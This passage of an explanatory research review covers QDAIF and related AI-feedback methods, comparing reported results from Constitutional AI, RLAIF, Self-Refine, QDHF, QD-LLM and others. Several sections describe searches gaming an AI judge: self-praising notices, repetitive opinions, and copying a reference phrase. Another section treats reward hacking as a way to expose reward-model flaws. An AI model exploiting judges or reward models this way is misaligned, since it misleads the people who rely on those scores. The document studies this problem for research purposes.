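| LMX-Replace, no seed texts | 0.417 | 0.833 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| LMX-Replace, seed texts | 0.500 | 0.739 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Questions did better than embeddings in all four comparisons on both measures. With only five texts per run, the sizes of the gaps mean little, but the embedding runs failed in an obvious way. The text with the highest similarity in any of the four sets was "You are an opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods," which both readers rated 1.

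The advantage was less consistent for sentiment labels. The model's answers to questions matched the readers' labels more often than embeddings did in the two standard setups, but less often in the two LMX-Replace setups. The main evidence for asking a model questions therefore comes from the quality results. A search can exploit questions too, as the repetitive opinions and self-praising notices show, but copying a reference phrase is a much easier exploit to find.

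### Larger writers and extra examples for the judge

Readers also rated genre stories from runs with larger writing models. Mean quality was 3.43 with the standard 13-billion-parameter model, 3.60 with 30 billion and 4.03 with 70 billion. The QD score had not improved in this way, so choosing a model by that score alone would have favored a smaller one and missed the stories readers liked best. Agreement between judge and readers on genre fell from 80% with the standard model to 73% with each of the larger ones.

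Another set of runs changed the judge's prompt. In the standard version, the judge gets only the question about genre. Here the team first showed it two, four or eight sample stories with the correct genre attached:

| Examples shown to the judge | Mean quality from readers | Agreement on genre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.43 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.10 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.93 | 67% |
| 8 | 4.03 | 57% |

With four or eight examples, readers liked the stories more but agreed less with the judge about their genre. Most disagreements were over stories the judge had called romances.

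The rise in quality is puzzling, because the examples were about genre and the quality question stayed the same. Any real effect must have come indirectly, by changing which stories competed for the same bin and then served as examples for new ones. The rise could also be due to chance, since the published averages and percentages all fit 30 ratings per setting, which would be 15 stories with two readers each.

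### Proposed remedies

The team suggests, but does not test, two ways to make the judge harder to exploit. One is to train it further on human feedback so that it learns to detect texts that get high scores they don't deserve. The other is to have several different models judge each text, in the hope that they make different errors and a text overrated by one will not be overrated by the rest.

Several judges might catch a notice that praises its own story, if at least one of them recognized that the notice was not a story. They would help less with repetitive opinions, since every judge could correctly answer that those texts are about vegetables. Fixing that problem would require also asking the judges whether the opinion is well written.

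## How QDAIF differs from other uses of AI and human feedback

Most methods that use AI feedback use it to train a model or improve a single answer. QDAIF leaves the writing model unchanged and doesn't revise texts in response to criticism. It uses the feedback only to decide which texts stay in the archive.

### Training a model or revising a text

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels of harm. They began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticize its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. The new answer advised against the break-in. After repeated rewrites, they trained a model on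 the final answers.

In a second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human judgments of helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give higher-scoring answers. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant at least as harmless as assistants trained on human labels of harm.

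The second stage is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that it performed about as well as training on human feedback for summaries and dialogue. They also tried taking the score directly from a language model during training, with no preference model in between, which worked better than standard RLAIF. This score resembles the answer to QDAIF's quality question, but training uses it to change the model's weights, the learned numbers the model uses to produce text.

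*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) doesn't change the model's weights. In the paper's tests, one model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it, for up to four rounds. The comments are meant to be specific, such as suggesting the formula N(N+1)/2 for a slow program that adds the numbers from 1 to N. On a task that reverses the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

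| Method | What the model judges | What the judgment changes | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI and RLAIF | Answers to a prompt | The model's weights | A model that gives better answers |
| Self-Refine | One draft | The next draft | One revised text |
| QDAIF | The quality and kind of each text | Which texts stay in the archive | A collection of different texts |

### When judging is easier than writing

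All these methods assume that a model can recognize a good text more easily than it can write one. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* cites Self-Refine's results in support, and on some tasks the gains are large. In dialogue, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined responses 74.6% of the time and its first drafts 25.4%.

In mathematics, though, Self-Refine raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced the small gain to the model's failure to detect errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains rose to more than 5%. In this task, then, the model had more trouble judging its answers than correcting them.

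The judge in QDAIF has a simpler task in one respect, because it doesn't have to explain how to improve a text. But it scores thousands of texts, and the search keeps the highest-rated ones, including any that the judge overrates. The overview *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the opposite. Having several people rate a text partly cancels out noise but not bias. For example, a judge that mistakes praise of a story for the story itself may do so every time.

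*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a biased or overconfident judge can distort the goal of training, which can affect everything the model later writes. In QDAIF, such a judge affects only the archive, where a user can read the texts and delete the bad ones.

### Training the writer on the archive

An archive could also provide training data. To test this, the QDAIF team took up to ten of the highest-rated texts from each bin during a search on the two-axis story grid. They trained the writing model to produce those texts from the prompts that had led to them, then continued the search with the retrained model.

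Training once made little difference. Updating all the weights lowered the QD score by 3.09 points on average, while training only small added layers lowered it by 0.33. Training repeatedly at regular intervals did more harm: the best setting scored 78.74 ± 5.10 out of 100, compared with 84.09 ± 1.91 without training. Most of the runs with repeated training also stopped improving early. The team suspects overfitting, in which the model learns the archived texts too closely and no longer writes new ones that can enter the archive.

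The two intervals overlap slightly, so the harm is likely but not certain. The result also applies only to training a model on its own texts while the search is running. In *Evolution through Large Models*, finetuning on filtered programs from several earlier runs raised the QD score.

### Learning the axes from people

QDAIF requires someone to name the diversity axes. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead learn them from judgments of similarity. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman worked on both papers.

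A person sees three items and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The method, QDHF, gives each item a position *z* on a small number of axes and adjusts the positions to fit the answers. If the person picks the second item, training reduces this loss:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\bigr)$$

*D* is the distance between two positions, and *m* is a margin. If *m* is 0.5, the second item is 0.4 from the first, and the third is 0.7 from the first, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the third item is at least 0.5 farther from the first than the second is. The learned axes form the grid for MAP-Elites. QDHF updates them four times during the first half of a search, because the random items it starts with may vary in different ways than the better items it finds later.

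On a task with a simulated robot arm, the true axes were the coordinates of the arm's endpoint. QDHF learned its axes from 1,000 judgments and reached a QD score of 72.5 out of 100, compared with 74.8 for a search given the true axes and 53.0 for the best method without feedback. These scores cover everything found during the search. For the final archive alone, QDHF scored 56.4, so its axes were more useful for guiding the search than for sorting the results.

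QDHF also produced varied pictures with Stable Diffusion. In a blind study, participants preferred QDHF's sets of pictures in 58.4% of responses and sets chosen only for matching the prompt in 31.9%. They judged QDHF's sets more diverse in two thirds of responses. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", one learned axis ran roughly from large bears to small ones and another from rocky landscapes to green ones, although nobody had specified either axis.

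The main advantage over naming axes in words is finding such differences that the user didn't ask for. However, the user needs many judgments and has to work out afterwards what each axis means. With QDAIF, a writer who wants stories ranging from romance to horror can ask for that range directly.

No person answered questions during these searches. In the robot tests, a program simulated the judgments from the true positions. For the pictures, a model trained on human similarity judgments predicted 10,000 answers. The same model also measured the diversity of the results. This is circular in the same way as QDAIF's scores, but the blind study supports QDHF independently. Ding's team did not test the method on text. A concurrent paper, *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), also asks people which two of three items differ most, and reports better results than QDHF on simulated control tasks.

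### Mapping what a reward model prefers

Researchers can also use QDAIF to study a judge. At a hackathon described in November 2023 on the blog of EleutherAI, an AI research group, Will Beddow, Matthew Bernstein and Chase Blagden replaced the quality question with a reward model trained on human preference data to score responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote poems, and the archive sorted them by genre and tone. After 2,500 rounds, sonnets and reflective poems had the lowest rewards.

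The map gives only a lower bound on the reward available in each bin, because the search cannot try every possible poem. If $F_b$ is the set of poems found for bin *b*, and *r* is the reward, then:

$$\max_{x \in F_b} r(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in b} r(x)$$

If the best sonnet found has a reward of 2, the maximum for sonnets is at least 2 but could be higher. A low value may therefore mean that the reward model scores sonnets low, that Llama writes them badly, or that the search tried too few. High values are more informative because each comes with a poem that received that reward. If the poem is bad, the reward model has a flaw. Reward hacking, which spoils an archive of stories, is therefore useful here because it exposes such flaws.

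### A later rival

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) introduced QD-LLM, which keeps the archive but changes how the model produces new texts. It places eight lists of numbers, containing about 32,000 numbers in all, in front of each request. Each list acts like a word in the prompt but needn't correspond to a real one. The search varies these numbers while the language model, Llama-3-70B, stays the same.

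| Creative writing | QD-LLM | QDAIF |
|---|---|---|
| QD score | 63.3 | 44.8 |
| Bins filled | 52% | 37% |

GPT-4 judged quality by coherence, fluency and relevance. Guo and colleagues checked its ratings against 300 human annotations and found a correlation of 0.84, but they did not have people compare the two methods' archives.

QD-LLM's QD score is about 40% higher than QDAIF's because it filled about 40% more bins. The average quality per filled bin was almost the same. QD-LLM computes its axes from embeddings and from formulas for sentiment, formality and readability, rather than from a judge's answers. The paper does not explain which questions its version of QDAIF used, or whether that version searched on the same axes. Each method was also limited to 500 evaluations for an archive of 512 bins, while the original QDAIF experiments used 2,000 rounds for 20 bins.

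The evolved numbers account for only part of QD-LLM's lead over QDAIF. On programming problems, QD-LLM scored 26.3 with the evolved numbers and 22.1 without them, while QDAIF scored 18.6. The reported number of model calls is also hard to reconcile with the method. One kind of change takes nine extra calls and occurs in 35% of rounds, which would add about 1,575 calls over 500 rounds, but the paper lists only 590 in total.

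Guo's team also used finished archives to train a different model, CodeLlama-7B. It solved 68.2% of held-out programming problems after training on QD-LLM's programs and 63.0% after training on QDAIF's. The difference suggests that the choice of archive matters for training, but it doesn't measure how much either archive improved CodeLlama.

### Training for quality and variety together

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each answer for its quality alone, which can make a model repeat its safest answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds diversity to the reward. Its method, DARLING, generates eight answers to each prompt and uses a classifier to identify which ones mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. DARLING multiplies this share by the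 quality reward.

If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes and has a diversity of 2/3. If its quality reward is 0.9, it would receive 0.6, while an equally good joke unlike all the others would receive 0.9. A unique joke with a quality reward of zero would receive nothing.

For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, training on quality alone cut the average number of distinct answers on a novelty test from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING also had a higher win rate on a general test of answer quality judged by GPT-4o, 55.2% compared with 48.7% for quality-only training.

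*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces another method, MoDA, which gives the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", and rewards it for answering differently in each role. An answer earns the diversity reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on five answers the original model gave to the same prompt. The QDAIF team had added a similar filter to novelty search, but with one fixed threshold for every text.

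A model trained with MoDA gave 40 different shades of blue when asked to name one a hundred times, compared with about 18 before training. The average distance between its answers to open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482, and its accuracy on general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The large rise in distance is unsurprising because training rewarded something close to that measure. Diversity measured with a separate classifier rose less, from 0.400 to 0.472. The quality threshold was essential, because rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied answers but made accuracy collapse when the model used its roles.

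A trained model can give varied answers without the new search that QDAIF needs for every topic. But unlike QDAIF, it doesn't let the user choose how the answers vary, and a label such as "role 3" doesn't indicate what kind of story to expect.

### Prompting for variety without a search

A simpler option is to have the model plan the variety before it writes. In *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, Farmer (2026) gives the extra model calls that QDAIF needs for judging as a reason to try this. He asked a model for 100 themes for a recipe book and then for ten recipes on each theme. To measure variety, he compared embeddings of the recipes with those of 168 human-written ones and counted how many human recipes had a generated one close by:

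| Method | Human recipes with a generated one nearby |
|---|---|
| Themes first | 47.0% |
| One recipe at a time, with a list of earlier titles to avoid | 35.1% |
| Repeated requests with a different random code in each | 13.1% |

Farmer turned off most of the randomness in the model's word choice, so repeated requests had little chance of producing different results. Planning the themes first also did better than the list of earlier titles, which is a stronger baseline. Planning took 104 requests for 1,000 recipes because each request could produce ten.

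In this method the model names the kinds itself, but it doesn't compare recipes on the same theme or use good ones as examples for writing better ones. Farmer didn't measure the quality of the recipes or QDAIF's performance on the task, so whether adding a judge and an archive would improve such a plan remains untested.
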